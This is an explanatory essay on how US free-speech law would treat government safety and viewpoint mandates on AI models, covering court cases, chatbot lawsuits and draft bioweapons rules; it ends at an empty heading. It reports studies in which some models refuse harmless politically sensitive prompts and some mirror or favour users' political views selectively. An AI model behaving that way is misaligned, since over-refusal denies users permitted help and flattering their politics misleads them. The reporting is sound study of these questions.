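# Safety Rules and Viewpoint Rules for AI Models: Where the Line Between Them Falls

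## What is the difference between a safety rule and a viewpoint rule for an AI model?

A large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is a program that has learned from enormous amounts of text and writes answers to what users type. Governments have begun to regulate those answers. Some of their demands concern danger or consumer information, such as requirements that a model not help anyone build a weapon or that it tell users it is a machine. Other demands concern race, history, politics or national values.

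A *safety mandate*, as used here, is a state requirement on a model whose stated aim is to prevent concrete harm or to inform users about the product. A *viewpoint mandate* is a state requirement that a model favour, avoid or balance positions on a disputed matter. A single rule can be both, because the first label depends on the government's stated aim and the second on what the rule requires.

Both kinds of rule can also appear in the same document. In April 2023 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, produced draft rules for generative AI. According to the legal scholar Sunstein's *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment* (2024), the draft would have required companies to reflect "socialist core values", avoid negative statements about the nation's leaders, respect intellectual property and not spread falsehoods. Many democratic legislators share the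 last two aims. Sunstein thought nothing of this sort was imaginable in the United States, Canada or Europe. That is a reasonable judgment of the draft as a whole, but it fits some of the individual rules less well, and each side of US politics now accuses the other of passing off viewpoint rules as safety or accuracy.

Safety rules and viewpoint rules are hard to tell apart partly because developers can use the same techniques to make a model decline questions about nerve agents or about a president. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) tested models on politically sensitive prompts drawn from controversial and censored material. Some models, including the Chinese DeepSeek R1 and the American Llama 3.1, refused prompts with negligible malicious intent. The paper calls this censorship, which may be too strong, because a refusal looks the same from outside whether a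 government ministry or a cautious product team ordered it.

### Where a model gets its behaviour

Developers shape a model in stages, which Timoneda (2026) describes in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across large collections of text. What it learns is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model. The model is not yet a good assistant at this point, because it may well follow the question "What is the capital of France?" with a similar question about Germany instead of an answer.

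Post-training teaches a model to answer prompts. The developer first shows the model examples of prompts with good responses, then has it write several answers to each prompt, which human annotators rank from best to worst. The developer uses those rankings to train a reward model, a second program that scores answers, and adjusts the original model until its answers score well. Someone has to tell the annotators what a good answer is. OpenAI publishes its rules as a Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its own a constitution. Anyone who writes such rules must decide which questions have a right answer and which are matters of opinion, and much of the dispute over viewpoint is about that decision.

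Developers add more controls after training. A system prompt gives the model standing instructions before the user writes anything. A classifier can block a request before it reaches the model, and an output filter can change an answer before it reaches the user. Developers combine these layers so that one safeguard catches what another misses. The second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes this strategy as defence-in-depth.

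A model can pick up political leanings from its training data before anyone writes a rule for it. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled the training data of three open models. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset, by ratios between about 1.7 and 6.3 to one, although only around one in twenty pre-training documents leaned either way. Across eight policy issues, the stances in the data correlated with those of the models at 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Eight issues and three fairly small models are not enough to prove that the data caused the leaning, but the result is evidence against the idea that a model is neutral until somebody interferes with it.

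Developers can and do change how their models respond to a user's politics. Timoneda ran 7,500 scripted conversations with assistants from six developers, randomly varying the user's political identity. Every system went along with the user on whether pineapple belongs on pizza, but they differed on abortion. OpenAI's GPT mirrored every user's view, Google's Gemma always refused, and xAI's Grok accommodated only conservatives. Anthropic's Claude answered strongly conservative users 35 percent of the time and almost nobody else. Because every system could take a side on pizza, Timoneda concludes that restraint on politics is a policy rather than an inability to take sides. That policy can also change without notice. Grok 3 accommodated both liberal and conservative users on abortion, but Grok 4.3 accommodated only conservatives.

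Outsiders usually cannot tell whether a given answer was shaped by the model's training, its system prompt or a filter. A government that wants to change a model's behavior will therefore probably write its demand about the model's outputs, and let the developer choose whether to retrain the model, rewrite the system prompt or add a filter.

### How a state can reach the model

The most visible channel is a statute. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines a demanding version, a licensing scheme with precedents in aviation and drug approval, under which a developer would have to demonstrate safety before release. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) discusses a much less demanding statute already in force, California's AB 2013, which requires developers to post a high-level summary of their training data.

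A state can also enforce a law that never mentions AI, or even speech. Justice Neil Gorsuch retells the classic American example in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026). California charged Paul Cohen under a law against disturbing the peace for wearing a jacket with a rude slogan against the draft in a courthouse corridor. The Court held in 1971 that the state could not punish him for the message. Governments are also large customers, and can write conditions into their contracts to buy models. Finally, an official can pressure a company by phone or threaten it in public without invoking any law, which lawyers call jawboning.

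Any of these channels can carry either kind of rule. A procurement contract, for example, can require both resistance to hacking and a particular position on immigration. The channel affects which legal doctrines apply, but the type of rule depends on what it demands. US free speech law has a detailed set of terms for classifying such demands.

### Content-neutral, content-based and viewpoint-based rules

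The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech". If a model's answers count as speech, or if users have a right to receive them, courts will classify rules about those answers as they classify rules about pamphlets and street signs.

The leading case is about street signs. The town of Gilbert, Arizona, allowed "ideological" signs of up to 20 square feet with no time limit. Political signs could be up to 32 square feet, but only around elections. Signs directing people to an event, such as a church service, could be at most six square feet and could stand only from 12 hours before the event until one hour after it. Good News Community Church depended on such signs because it owned no building and held its services in schools and other borrowed places. The town cited the church twice, and its pastor, Clyde Reed, sued.

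In *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against a town whose sign code was *content-based*, meaning that it treated signs differently depending on their message. A rule on the size, lighting or building materials of all signs would have been *content-neutral*, because it would apply regardless of the sign's message. The town argued that it favoured no candidate, church or idea, but the Court held that this did not make the code content-neutral. Similarly, a law that banned sound trucks for political speech but for no other speech would be content-based even if it applied equally to every party.

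A *viewpoint-based* rule is a content-based rule that treats one side of a question worse than another. The University of Virginia paid some of the costs of student publications but refused to subsidise *Wide Awake*, a magazine that Ronald Rosenberger had co-founded to discuss campus and community issues from a Christian perspective. Middle Tennessee State University's encyclopedia entry *Rosenberger v. Rectors and Visitors of the University of Virginia* summarises the Supreme Court's 1995 ruling that the University of Virginia could not discriminate by viewpoint in funding publications. It did not have to fund student magazines, but once it chose to, it could not exclude one for its perspective.

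Sunstein applies the distinction to AI. A law that forbids AI to make negative statements about the president is viewpoint-based. A law that forbids AI to discuss foreign policy at all is content-based, though it takes no side. A public university's ban on language models in examinations is content-neutral, and so is a law that lets people use AI only between 9:00 and 9:15 in the evening. The time limit would still fail, because even a content-neutral rule needs an adequate reason. Sunstein adds that courts should treat a topic ban as viewpoint-based if its purpose is to suppress a particular view, as when legislators ban talk of foreign policy to suppress criticism of their own policy.

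After a court classifies a rule, it picks a level of scrutiny, which determines how strong the government's justification must be. The outline below follows Sunstein for content-neutral rules and Sokhansanj and Arnold for all other rules.

| Level of scrutiny | Where it applies | What the government must show | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Content-based rules, with viewpoint-based ones the most suspect | A compelling interest and a narrowly tailored rule | The rule rarely survives |
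| Intermediate | Content-neutral rules | A significant interest, narrow tailoring, and ample other ways to communicate | The rule often survives |
| Intermediate, commercial version | Limits on commercial speech such as advertising | A substantial interest that the rule directly advances, with no more restriction than necessary | The rule can survive |
| *Zauderer* review | Purely factual and uncontroversial disclosures in commercial speech | A reasonable link to a substantial interest, and no undue burden | The rule usually survives |

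A few old categories of speech, such as fraud and defamation, mostly fall outside this scheme. Sunstein thinks the same is true when a machine produces the speech, so a rule against AI-written libel or false advertising may raise no constitutional problem. Even within these categories, a rule that punishes only one side's abuses can face strict scrutiny.

Courts will treat a neutral-looking rule as content-based if officials adopted it because they dislike a message. But the Supreme Court held in *Reed* that an innocuous justification cannot make a content-based law neutral, and AI safety is such a justification. A legislature that sincerely wants to protect people may therefore still write a content-based rule, or a viewpoint-based one.

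In *Chiles*, the Supreme Court considered a Colorado law that barred licensed counsellors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity. The state cited evidence linking such therapy to depression and suicide attempts. The lower courts treated the law as a regulation of professional conduct, asked only whether it was rational, and refused to block it. The Supreme Court reversed by eight votes to one. Kaley Chiles, the counsellor who sued, only talks to her clients. The law let her help a gay teenager accept his orientation but not try to change it, which made it viewpoint-based as applied to her. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson dissented, arguing that the state was regulating a dangerous medical treatment and affected speech only because this treatment consists of talking. If a legislature applied Colorado's rule to a chatbot, its stated aim would be safety, but it would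 also dictate which viewpoint the chatbot could express.

### Why a ban on bioweapons help is not "content-neutral"

Safety mandates are content-based in the legal sense, although their defenders sometimes call them content-neutral, meaning that they have nothing to do with politics. For example, to obey a duty to refuse detailed help with biological weapons, a model has to work out what a request is about. The duty covers a question about how to make a pathogen spread more easily but not one about how to make bread rise. It is content-based because it depends on subject matter. Sunstein observes that most imaginable restrictions on AI depend on the content of what it produces.

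The Supreme Court considered a similar question in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). A federal law bans "material support" for certain foreign terrorist organisations, and the Court had to decide whether the law could stop people from giving such groups training and expert advice, including advice on settling disputes peacefully under international law. The government argued that the law regulated conduct, but the Court held, as the majority in *Chiles* recalls, that in this application it regulated speech based on its content. The government still won, so a content-based rule can be upheld.

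A bioweapons rule need not favour any viewpoint. A model that obeys it can still argue for or against the treaty that bans such weapons, or describe the history of the states that built them. But a carelessly drafted rule that made the model refuse anything that makes biological weapons "look acceptable" would suppress one side of an argument, even if few people hold that view.

The law is unsettled on how much weight courts should give the difference between a topic and a viewpoint. Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, wrote in *Chiles* that a content-based but viewpoint-neutral law would have raised "a different and more difficult question". She wrote that courts have often relaxed their scrutiny when a law poses no realistic danger that officials are suppressing ideas. She had made the argument earlier in a separate opinion in *Reed*, which The Volokh Conspiracy's *Justice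 Kagan's Arguments for "Relax[ing] Our Guard"* (2026), a post on a law professors' blog, presents alongside the newer one. In *Reed*, she described strict scrutiny of content-based laws as a buffer zone around viewpoint discrimination and added that the zone need not extend forever.

Justice Samuel Alito, also writing separately in *Reed*, was more suspicious of topic rules. He argued that they favour people who do not want to disturb the status quo, and so carry the same dangers as viewpoint rules in a subtler form. Each argument fits some rules for AI models better than others. It is hard to name a public debate that is harmed when a model withholds a recipe for a pathogen, but a ban on mentioning foreign policy clearly harms debate on that subject.

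### Eight test cases

All of this vocabulary is American. European courts ask instead whether a limit on speech is proportionate to a legitimate aim, and the Chinese draft openly prescribed values. To be a useful principle, a line between safety and viewpoint has to work for mandates from several legal traditions.

The eight sample mandates differ in form as well as in subject. The training-data summary is modelled on California's AB 2013, and the socialist values mandate echoes the Chinese draft. Some mandates tell a model what to refuse, and one tells it what to say. The training-data rule applies to the developer and doesn't restrict the model's answers. Two others describe what a model must be or uphold, so someone else has to work out what it should say.

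1. A model must refuse to give detailed help with biological weapons.
2. A model must tell users that it is an AI.
3. A model must come with a published summary of its training data.
4. A model must not encourage self-harm.
5. A model must not produce discrimination against protected groups.
6. A model must be "truth-seeking" and "ideologically neutral".
7. A model must not deny the Holocaust.
8. A model must uphold "core socialist values".

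## Are a model's answers protected speech at all?

American courts apply the levels of scrutiny only when a law restricts something that the First Amendment covers. If it doesn't cover a model's answers, a state would need little more than a plausible reason to forbid models from helping with biological weapons or from criticising the governor. The Supreme Court has not decided whether the First Amendment covers these answers, and trial judges have so far avoided a final ruling.

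The philosopher Brown (2026), in *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence*, imagines two laws. In the first, a government worried about safety requires AI companies above a certain size to stop their chatbots from giving detailed weapons instructions, generating dangerous conspiracy theories or encouraging self-harm. This law isn't purely about safety, since someone has to decide which conspiracy theories are dangerous. In the second, a government worried about liberal bias orders companies to make their chatbots' political information reflect diverse viewpoints. Brown asks whether such laws might violate the speech rights of the model, the user or the developer. Brown doubts that the model has any, because it is unclear what a right would protect in a machine without interests, which leaves the rights of users and developers to consider.

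### What judges have said about chatbots

A 14-year-old boy killed himself after talking to a chatbot modelled on a queen from *Game of Thrones*. His mother sued the company behind the chatbot in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, and the company asked a federal court in Orlando to dismiss the case. *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes the company's two main arguments. The company argued that courts had consistently dismissed similar claims against media companies, including claims over suicides. It also argued that a win for the mother would violate users' right to receive speech, because she wanted the court to order changes to the chatbot.

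In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let the case go ahead. She wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" that the output is speech. Courthouse News quoted that passage but reported, more strongly, that she said the company's language models are not speech. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog, notes that the heading of that part of her order adds "at this stage". The company had compared chatbots to media that courts already protect, but Conway thought it had not explained how they were alike. She did find that users have a right to receive the chatbot's output, and, according to the Free Speech Center at MTSU, she allowed the company to assert that right for them.

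FIRE, a free speech organisation, argued in a brief that the ruling broke with a long tradition of applying the First Amendment to new media. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* explains that a defendant has no automatic right to appeal immediately when a judge refuses to dismiss a case. The parties have since settled, so the order remains one trial judge's provisional view, and it does not bind other courts.

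Garcia's lawyers based the case on faulty design, such as missing safeguards for children. Lyons (2026) argues in *AI Speech is Protected, But Not Immune From Liability* that this framing should not have mattered, because the alleged harm came entirely from what the chatbot said. On that view, a court should apply strict scrutiny to the lawsuit just as it would to a statute banning the same words.

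Lawsuits over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University may produce a clearer answer. A widow who says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack has told a federal court that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss three suits. It argues that chatbots aren't liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. The motions were still pending in October 2026, and OpenAI could win on ordinary liability law without the court deciding the speech question.

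Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026) describes a First Amendment challenge by Elon Musk's company xAI to a Minnesota law against apps that make fake nude images of people. The judge ruled against xAI in September. The article attributes this to the company waiting almost three months to sue, which undercut its claim of irreparable harm. The ruling therefore doesn't settle whether generated images are speech.

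### *Moody v. NetChoice*

The most important precedent concerns social media. In 2021 Florida and Texas restricted how large platforms could moderate posts. Texas's law barred them from removing, demoting or labeling a post because of its viewpoint. One federal appeals court blocked Florida's law, but another sided with Texas, reasoning that a platform's moderation is not speech at all.

In *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court sent both cases back. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Facebook and YouTube, had challenged the laws as a whole, but neither appeals court had weighed their lawful applications against their unlawful ones. Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion still explained the errors in the ruling for Texas, using Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's homepage as examples.

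Kagan started with older cases in which a state had made one party carry another's message. Florida could not force a newspaper to print a politician's reply to criticism, and Massachusetts could not force the organisers of a St. Patrick's Day parade to admit a gay pride group. But California could make a shopping centre admit people handing out leaflets, because its owner did not claim to be expressing anything. A court therefore has to ask whether the regulated party is expressing something of its own, and whether the rule would change that expression.

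Kagan thought choosing posts for a feed was clearly expression, because the platforms write standards describing what they disfavour and build algorithms to apply them. It didn't matter to her that they carry nearly everything users submit, since the parade's organisers had also welcomed nearly everyone. Nor did it matter that readers won't mistake a stranger's post for Facebook's opinion. Her list of posts that the platforms could no longer disfavour under the Texas law included those supporting Nazi ideology and those encouraging teenage suicide. On this reading, even a safety rule such as a ban on encouraging self-harm disfavours a viewpoint.

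Texas also had the wrong purpose. It wanted to correct a mix of posts that it considered skewed against conservatives, and Kagan wrote that a state may not interfere with private speech "to advance its own vision of ideological balance". That purpose fails even intermediate scrutiny, which requires an aim unrelated to suppressing expression, so she didn't need to apply strict scrutiny. Texas replied that it was preventing viewpoint discrimination, but Kagan answered that the Court uses that phrase for something governments may not do, and that private companies may decide which views to convey. A state that wants a wider range of views can use other means, such as competition law.

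If developers count as speakers, Brown's viewpoint-diversity law would probably fail under this reasoning. But only five justices joined that part of the opinion. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson accepted the general principles but declined to apply them yet. Justice Samuel Alito, writing for three justices, thought the Court did not need to discuss the feeds.

### Does a developer speak through its model?

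Kagan's reasoning covers companies that apply their own standards. In a footnote, she set aside feeds that respond "solely to how users act online". Justice Amy Coney Barrett, whose vote Kagan needed for her majority, wrote that if people decide to remove posts promoting a certain candidate and build an algorithm to find them, the algorithm carries out their choice. She wasn't sure that any human makes an expressive choice when a platform's owners tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and a large language model determines what is hateful. Alito raised a similar doubt, because the people who build such systems often cannot explain the systems' decisions.

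Post-training resembles both of Barrett's examples. A developer that writes rules for its model and trains the model to follow them has made a choice about content, but the model also applies what it learned to conversations that nobody foresaw. The developer's claim to protection is probably strongest on subjects where the developer has a deliberate policy, as it may on politics, and weaker for a strange remark at the end of a long conversation.

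*AI and the First Amendment* (Barthold, 2026) argues that the precedents apply easily. Barthold, who works at the think tank TechFreedom, notes that developers select training data, set the model's goals, build filters and decide what it will refuse. That looks like the editorial control that the Supreme Court protects for newspapers, parades and social media. Calling a model a "product" doesn't change this, because books and films are products too. EFF, a digital rights group, has emphasised that the platforms in *Moody* were claiming their own right, separate from their users' rights. EFF was writing about social media, but a developer would need to make the same kind of claim.

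Barthold's side can also cite *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), in which the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to children. Kagan quoted that decision for the principle that the basics of free speech law "do not vary" as technology advances. This is good authority against treating AI as an exception merely because it is new. But people wrote those games, and the case does not show that a chatbot's reply has an author in the same sense, which is roughly what Conway was asking to be shown.

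Lower courts disagree about whether automated choices are speech. As Brown recounts, a federal appeals court held in 2024 that TikTok speaks through its recommendation algorithm. In August 2026 Judge Edward Davila refused to block a California law that restricts personalised feeds for children. He described such feeds as a "mirror" of users' own interests (Stanciuc, *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*, 2026). According to Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026), a scathing account that quotes the order, Davila found that Meta, YouTube and TikTok had not yet shown their feeds to be expressive, and wrote that relying on an algorithm's "number-crunching capabilities is not an expressive judgment".

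Brown argues that a prediction can be expressive. To reduce polarisation, a company might build an algorithm that promotes posts political opponents both like, and that would be as expressive as a rule against hate speech. If courts nevertheless extend Davila's reasoning to chatbots, some developers may fare better than others. In Timoneda's tests, Gemma always refused to take a side on abortion, which looks more like an editorial policy than GPT's mirroring of each user.

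Brown also doubts that every guardrail is expressive. Under *Spence v. Washington* (1974), conduct counts as expression if someone intends it to convey a message that an audience would recognise. A user may not recognise any message when a chatbot steers away from a sexual conversation.

### The case that nobody is speaking

In *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024), Salib argues that nobody with First Amendment rights communicates through a chatbot's answers. Developers build a model to produce nearly any statement, including ideas they have never considered and opinions they would reject. They don't write its weights by hand and cannot reliably predict its replies. Salib compares them to parents, who do not speak through their children. Users aren't speaking either, because they ask questions to get something other than their own thoughts. The model has no constitutional rights, and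 a company has speech rights only to protect the speech of the people behind it.

The comparison with parents fits an answer about beetles, which the developer's engineers may know nothing about, better than it fits a refusal to discuss abortion, which the developer may have deliberately trained the model to give. Salib's point about authorship still somewhat weakens the *Moody* analogy, because every post on a Facebook feed came from a user before Facebook ranked it, whereas a chatbot's answer may contain ideas that no person has ever expressed or approved.

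Salib believes that effective safety law depends on models' answers not being protected speech. If they were protected, a rule against dangerous instructions would normally face strict scrutiny. Salib wants regulators to be able to act when a model explains how to make rat poison, because users keep finding ways around safeguards and the same model might later explain how to make nerve gas. Under strict scrutiny, a court could reject that power as too broad. The incitement test from *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969) would fit even worse, because it requires that the speaker intended to cause imminent lawless action, and a model can produce dangerous instructions that nobody intended.

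This argument probably overstates the danger to the narrowest safety laws. Salib accepts that a ban covering only the deadliest instructions might survive strict scrutiny, and *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* shows that some content-based rules have survived it. The argument matters more for broader rules that include a margin of safety.

### The user's right to receive an answer

A court can protect a model's answers without deciding whose speech they are. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), one of Barthold's examples, the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people confirm with the post office that they wanted to receive foreign political propaganda. The Court relied on Americans' right to read the propaganda, so it did not need to give the foreign senders any rights. The same reasoning could protect American users of a Chinese model such as DeepSeek, even though, as Barrett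 pointed out in *Moody*, foreign companies abroad have no First Amendment rights.

Sunstein relies on *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), in which the Supreme Court let the US government refuse a visa to a Belgian Marxist but recognised that the refusal affected Americans who wanted to hear him. Sunstein concludes that the state must justify any restriction on speech that people want to hear, even if the source has no rights. The legal scholars Volokh, Lemley and Henderson, whom Brown quotes, similarly argue that a law restricting AI output on abortion or climate change would keep users from arguments they might find persuasive.

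Users' right to receive information seems the soundest basis for protecting chatbot answers, because a judge can apply it without deciding what a model is or what its developer meant. Conway did so in *Garcia*. But this right works better against laws that remove arguments from answers than against laws that add them, since a user has a stronger complaint about missing an argument than about hearing an extra one. Brown notes that a right to information could even support laws requiring media to present different views fairly. In US law, the main objection to forced additions belongs to the speaker that must carry them, such as a newspaper or parade organiser. Anyone who denies that developers speak through their models therefore gives up the best objection to Brown's viewpoint-diversity law.

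### What follows if answers have no protection

Barthold warns that "all bets are off" if the First Amendment does not protect AI. The government could order a model to refuse to discuss Gaza, or to treat diversity programmes as toxic. That is right if answers have no protection at all. Duties to refuse help with biological weapons, to uphold "core socialist values", to be "ideologically neutral" and to favour one party would then all face the same undemanding test. A duty to publish a summary of training data is different, because the developer writes the summary and could still object to compelled speech even if its model's answers had no protection.

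Salib doesn't go that far, arguing instead that the First Amendment gives weaker protection to listening and to tools that help people speak, and that a model's answers can qualify as either. On his view, courts would often apply intermediate scrutiny. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* takes the same approach in defending a California bill on catastrophic risks. It accepts that courts should strike down a law forbidding AI to criticise the government, but compares the safety bill to a ban on outdoor fires in a dry year, which is lawful even though it also stops protesters from burning effigies.

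*Moody* supports this reply. Texas lost under the intermediate standard because of its purpose, and a state that orders chatbots to be more balanced has much the same purpose. A court could therefore uphold a weapons rule and strike down a viewpoint rule without calling the answers protected speech. Salib's side holds that developers don't speak through their models because they don't build them to say anything in particular. It could also argue that a government that orders a model to uphold a doctrine forces the developer to build a model that does say something in particular.

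These replies depend heavily on how judges treat the government's purpose. Texas's purpose was easy to identify because its governor announced that silencing conservative views was about to become illegal. A more careful legislature could cite accuracy or consumer protection instead. Kagan was writing about interference with private speakers, so a judge who believes nobody is speaking when a model answers may decide her reasoning doesn't apply.

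If a model's answers receive full protection, Lyons expects courts to strike down laws against chatbot messages that promote self-harm as well as laws that impose viewpoint neutrality. Weaker protection would give courts a better chance of separating these two kinds of law, but it could also lead them to uphold contested rules as safety measures. Salib counts models that "profess and act on racist attitudes" among the dangers that safety law should address. Yet Salib acknowledges that for human speech, even a law that singles out racist "fighting words" is unconstitutional viewpoint discrimination. Under the weaker standard, a state might be able to impose a rule on a chatbot that it could not impose on a person.

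## May the state require a model to refuse dangerous requests?

The duty to refuse detailed help with biological weapons is the easiest of the eight test cases to defend. Almost nobody wants a chatbot to teach people how to start an epidemic, and a refusal leaves users free to hold any opinion about such weapons. But the duty is content-based, so if courts give a model's answers full protection, the government will have to satisfy strict scrutiny or show that the answers belong to a kind of speech that gets less protection.

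Lawfare argues that the state could require a model to refuse dangerous requests. It predicts that the hazardous capabilities covered by California's 2024 bill on catastrophic risks, which the governor later vetoed, would "almost certainly" count as speech integral to crime or as material help to terrorists. That is probably too optimistic, because the precedents involve people who knew whom they were helping or what they were publishing, and a developer usually knows neither.

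### Opinions and instructions

In 1964 Clarence Brandenburg, a Ku Klux Klan leader in Ohio, invited a television crew to film a rally, where he spoke of possible "revengeance" against the government. Ohio convicted him of advocating violence. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969) the Supreme Court overturned the conviction, holding that a state may punish advocacy of lawbreaking only when the speaker aims to incite imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. The First Amendment protects teaching in the abstract that violence is justified. If the same rule applies to a model's answers, the state cannot require a model to refuse to write an essay arguing that biological weapons are morally no worse than bombs.

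Instructions for committing a crime are different from arguments in favor of it. In 1993 James Perry murdered Mildred Horn, her eight-year-old son and the boy's nurse in Maryland. Horn's former husband had hired him, and Perry had followed the advice in *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers. The victims' families sued the publisher, Paladin, for aiding the murders. A trial judge thought that *Brandenburg* protected the book, but a federal appeals court disagreed in *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), because the book went beyond arguing that killing people was acceptable and explained step by step how to do it.

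*Rice* helps a government that wants to stop a model from giving out weapons protocols, but Paladin had made the unusual concession, for the purposes of its motion, that it intended to help murderers. The court warned that the First Amendment may bar liability when a publisher merely knows or could foresee that somebody might misuse its information. Most AI developers are in that position, much like the publisher of a chemistry textbook. Paladin settled before trial, so no jury decided what it had intended.

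Another exception covers speech that is integral to a crime. In *Giboney v. Empire Storage & Ice* (1949), the Supreme Court let Missouri stop a union from picketing an ice company, because the picketing was meant to force the company into an illegal agreement. Courts also apply the exception to criminal solicitation. A protocol that a model gives to a terrorist may be integral to a crime, but the same protocol given to a curious student isn't, and the model often has no information that distinguishes the two. A legislature can't solve this by making the answer itself a crime, because then it could remove protection from any speech by banning it.

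### Publishing a secret

*United States v. Progressive* (1979) is the closest precedent for suppressing weapons information intended for the general public. *The Progressive*, a magazine, planned to print an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had relied on public sources and interviews, and wanted to show that secrecy was keeping the public out of the debate about nuclear weapons. The government sued under the Atomic Energy Act, under which weapons design information can be secret even if a private citizen worked it out. Judge Robert Warren accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide but blocked its publication because he thought a mistaken ruling against the government could contribute to a nuclear war.

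An order that stops speech before publication is called a prior restraint. Mark and Scher explain that courts presume classic prior restraints unconstitutional unless the government can show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. The harm from an epidemic is certainly irreparable, but immediacy is harder to show because someone who reads a protocol still needs materials, a laboratory and some skill.

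The case is also a weak precedent, since it produced only a preliminary order from one trial judge. The government dropped it six months later, after a newspaper had printed a letter containing much of the same information, and the magazine then published the article. Developers could similarly argue that much of what a model tells users is already public, since models learn largely from public text. The best reply is that a model can assemble facts from scattered papers and correct a user's mistakes, which a library cannot do. If that is right, a government should regulate only the help a model gives beyond the public facts.

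### Helping a terrorist group

*Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) is the strongest Supreme Court authority for a weapons rule. The Court upheld a ban on giving foreign terrorist groups even advice on peaceful activities, reasoning that such help could free up a group's resources and lend it legitimacy. It deferred to the government's judgment about national security and did not require proof that any particular lesson would lead to an attack. If Congress can stop a lawyer from teaching a terrorist group about international law, it can presumably stop a company from teaching the same group to grow anthrax.

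But the law covered only people who knowingly worked with or for a listed foreign group. Anyone could still praise those groups independently, and the Court declined to say that Congress could restrict independent speech or apply the same ban to domestic organisations. A duty to refuse dangerous requests from every user is much broader, because almost no users have any connection to terrorism.

### Regulating what a tool does

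A government can also argue that it is regulating a tool's function rather than any message. Courts have accepted this for some software. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a hacker magazine had posted code that unlocked encrypted DVDs. A federal appeals court agreed that code can be speech, but it applied intermediate scrutiny to an order against posting the code and upheld it, because the order targeted the code's ability to make a computer unlock a film.

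A program can be both functional and expressive. Mark and Scher describe the case of Daniel Bernstein, who needed a government licence to publish Snuffle, an encryption program he had developed as an academic project. A trial court agreed with him that the software was a form of communication, and later courts have based protection on how functional a program is. Lawfare treats model weights as mostly functional, since no person wrote them and even experts struggle to read them. On this view, a state that restricts the release of a dangerous model's weights is regulating what the weights do.

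The argument is much weaker for a written answer. A protocol in plain English is useful only because a person reads and understands it, so its function depends on its message. The Court rejected a similar argument in *Humanitarian Law Project*, where the government said it was regulating conduct. The functional approach therefore fits rules about releasing weights, or about AI agents that order materials and run laboratory equipment, better than rules about what a chatbot may write. To apply intermediate scrutiny to a chatbot's text, a court would need something like Salib's theory that answers deserve only the weaker protection given to tools and listeners.

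According to Lawfare, a regulator would fail even intermediate scrutiny if it rejected developers' safety certifications without reading them or deliberately set standards that nobody could meet.

### One duty in three drafts

A narrow bioweapons rule might survive even strict scrutiny. The government's interest is obviously compelling, and punishing an attacker afterwards does not undo an epidemic. Whether the rule really is narrow depends on its wording. Suppose that a legislature is choosing among these three drafts:

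- **Uplift ban:** A model must not give information that would materially help someone make or release a biological weapon, beyond what that person could easily find in public sources.
- **Information ban:** A model must not provide dangerous information about biology.
- **Trust ban:** A model must not produce output that undermines trust in biosecurity policy.

The drafts give very different results for ordinary requests.

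| Request | Uplift ban | Information ban | Trust ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed steps for making a virus spread more easily | Refuse | Refuse | Answer |
| How botulism develops in home-canned food | Answer | Unclear | Answer |
| A history of the Soviet anthrax leak of 1979 | Answer | Unclear | Answer |
| An essay arguing that the rules on virus research are useless | Answer | Probably answer | Refuse |
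| An essay defending those rules | Answer | Answer | Answer |

The uplift ban has the best chance in court. It is content-based, but it applies equally to people who support biosecurity rules and people who oppose them. It also hinders vaccine researchers, who sometimes need the same information as attackers, though a legislature could reduce this problem by exempting verified laboratories. The harder problem is that a model lacks information about what a user could find or understand without it, so a cautious developer will make it refuse some harmless questions too.

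The information ban is overbroad. Courts call a law *overbroad* if it has a substantial number of unconstitutional applications relative to its legitimate ones. Almost any information about infection could be dangerous to someone, including facts that cooks and farmers need to stay safe. The text of this ban is also neutral between viewpoints, but officials could easily use it against views they dislike. For example, they could call the evidence for a theory about how a pandemic began dangerous.

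The trust ban is viewpoint-based, because it forbids criticism of a policy and permits praise. It would still favour one side even if the government sincerely argued that public trust saves lives during an outbreak. The ban is also a bad safety rule, since it would let a model explain how to make a virus more contagious as long as the answer didn't criticise the policy.

A legislature could make the uplift ban unconstitutional in the same way by applying it only to users who criticise the government. The Supreme Court gave a similar example in *R.A.V. v. City of St. Paul* (1992). The government may specifically ban threats against the president, but it may not ban only those that mention his policy on aid to inner cities.

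### Minnesota's ban on nudification tools

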